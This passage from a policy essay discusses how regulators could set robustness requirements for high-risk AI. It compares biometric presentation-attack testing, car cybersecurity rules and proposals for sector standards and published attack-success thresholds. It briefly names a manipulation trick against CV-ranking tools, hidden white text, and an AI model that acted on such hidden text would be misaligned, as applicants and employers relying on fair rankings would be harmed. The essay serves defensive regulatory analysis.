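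The *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered security more broadly, through interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 that already used it, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI and 13% weren't sure. Yet 90% of all 350 had at least one general arrangement for managing cybersecurity risk, such as a formal policy. A company can evidently have a security management system that overlooks its AI.

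DSIT's more recent *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) similarly found that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its security risks, according to the law firm summary at Alston Privacy. This doesn't show that practice has worsened since 2024, because the later figure includes businesses that were only considering AI.

Both British surveys mainly concern businesses that use AI, and most of those in the 2024 survey had bought it from someone else. The companies that develop high-risk systems may well know more. None of these surveys tested whether any system resisted an attack.

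### Fake fingerprints and connected cars

Biometric testing shows how numerical measures can work in practice. In a *presentation attack*, someone shows a sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone fingerprint. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test for such attacks and report the results. Its measures include the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users it mistakes for fakes, so a system can't get a good report by rejecting everyone.

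The standard contains no pass mark, so organisations that rely on the tests set their own. Google's rules for Android phones, for example, have used limits of 7% for the strongest class of face or fingerprint unlocking and 20% for the next.

Under the standard, testers report the results for each type of fake separately. An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tester tries ten types of fake equally often, and nine never work but the tenth, a mask, works 60% of the time. The average success rate is 6%, which would meet a limit of 7%, but anyone who buys that mask can expect to get in within two or three attempts. A standard for ranking tools should likewise set a limit for each known trick rather than for the average success rate.

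Cars are subject to a management-based scheme, UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU and many countries outside it. A manufacturer can get approval for a type of vehicle only after an authority has certified the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. The authority also has a vehicle tested to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

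A process rule like this one can keep a product off the market. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan in the EU because the older design didn't meet the new cybersecurity rules and updating it would have cost too much. That doesn't prove that the cars still on sale are harder to hack.

The difference between the schemes fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory. A fingerprint reader does one thing, so a laboratory can make a set of fakes and count how many fool it. A car contains dozens of computers from different suppliers and stays on the road for many years, so no single test could cover it. The ranking tool is like the fingerprint reader when an applicant uses a known trick such as white text, and more like the car when she invents a new one.

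Other AI laws have relied on process too. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires risk management for the most powerful models and for "high-impact" uses. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, supported by risk management programmes and impact assessments. Neither law set a numerical level of resistance to faults or attacks, and Colorado's had no separate robustness requirement like Article 15.

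### Standards for each sector

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system of standards to account for differences between uses. General standards would set common principles and terms for all high-risk AI. More detailed standards for each field would list the disturbances its systems are likely to face, with their causes and possible remedies. For lifts, the list might include beds in the doorway, dirty lenses and low sunlight.

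The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, linked to the risks they address. Providers could suggest new methods and share their experience. The repository would cover the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under an authority's supervision.

This would remove much of the guesswork. A lift maker would no longer have to decide alone whether to test for sunlight, and an assessor would notice if it skipped that test. Comparisons would also be fairer, because competing lifts would be tested against the same disturbances.

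However, the repository would be difficult to run. Tamponi and colleagues cite a similar OECD catalogue and note that it is out of date. Providers would have good reasons to recommend tests their own products pass, and few would want to tell competitors about their failures. The standards bodies would therefore need expert staff to check the suggestions and remove outdated methods.

New methods in the repository would serve only as guidance until an official standard included them. Following one would give no presumption of conformity, so a newer test could give a provider better evidence but less legal protection than an older one. The Commission would have to cite updated standards quickly to avoid this.

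The proposal also leaves open who sets the required level of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on acceptable thresholds, but providers would still choose from a range of options. For example, a standard could list every disturbance a lift might face and still let the lift's maker decide how often the detector may fail.

### Thresholds that the provider publishes

Another compromise is to let the provider choose the threshold but require it to publish the number and meet it. The AI Act already requires providers to set thresholds in advance and tell deployers what level to expect. Full publication would also let rivals, researchers and rejected applicants see the number.

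A published threshold gives the authority something definite to enforce, so inspectors don't need to debate what "appropriate" means. It also suits very different products, because each provider can choose a level its own product can reach.

The drawback is that the provider has a reason to understate its system's robustness. A provider whose tests show one attack in a thousand succeeding might declare one in fifty, to be safe in an inspection. Competition would discourage this if customers compared the figures, but they may not. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 39% of businesses didn't expect any specific security requirements or features to be built into AI companies' products, and another 33% weren't sure. An employer may also care less about a manipulated ranking than the applicant who loses an interview because of it.

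Published figures can mislead even careful customers, because a provider that tests its filter only with plain white text will usually report a lower attack success rate than one that hires an expert to attack its filter. Publication therefore works best when all providers run the same basic test and report the results of any harder tests separately.

A minimum level would stop providers from setting their targets too low. The American meat rules are a useful model because plants set their own limits for each step of production but also had to meet official limits for bacteria. For tools that rank CVs, a standard could cap the success rate of each well-known trick and the share of honest CVs the tool rejects. The provider would declare its own robustness level against attacks by experts who know the defences, and would have to keep looking for new tricks. Once a new trick became common and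 easy to test, the standards bodies could add it to the standard.

A large enough test for the official limit can reliably reject weak tools while rarely failing robust ones. Suppose regulators want to reject tools that a particular trick fools 1% of the time. If testers submit 1,000 fresh CVs and pass a tool only if the trick works on four or fewer, such a tool has about a 3% chance of passing. A tool that the trick fools 0.1% of the time would pass in more than 99% of tests. Testers could run this automatically, so even a small provider could afford it.

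The Commission's standardisation request allows specifications for particular sectors, so CEN and CENELEC could write such a standard without any change to Article 15. Agreeing on the numbers would be harder, because companies that sell these tools can sit on the committees that write the standards.
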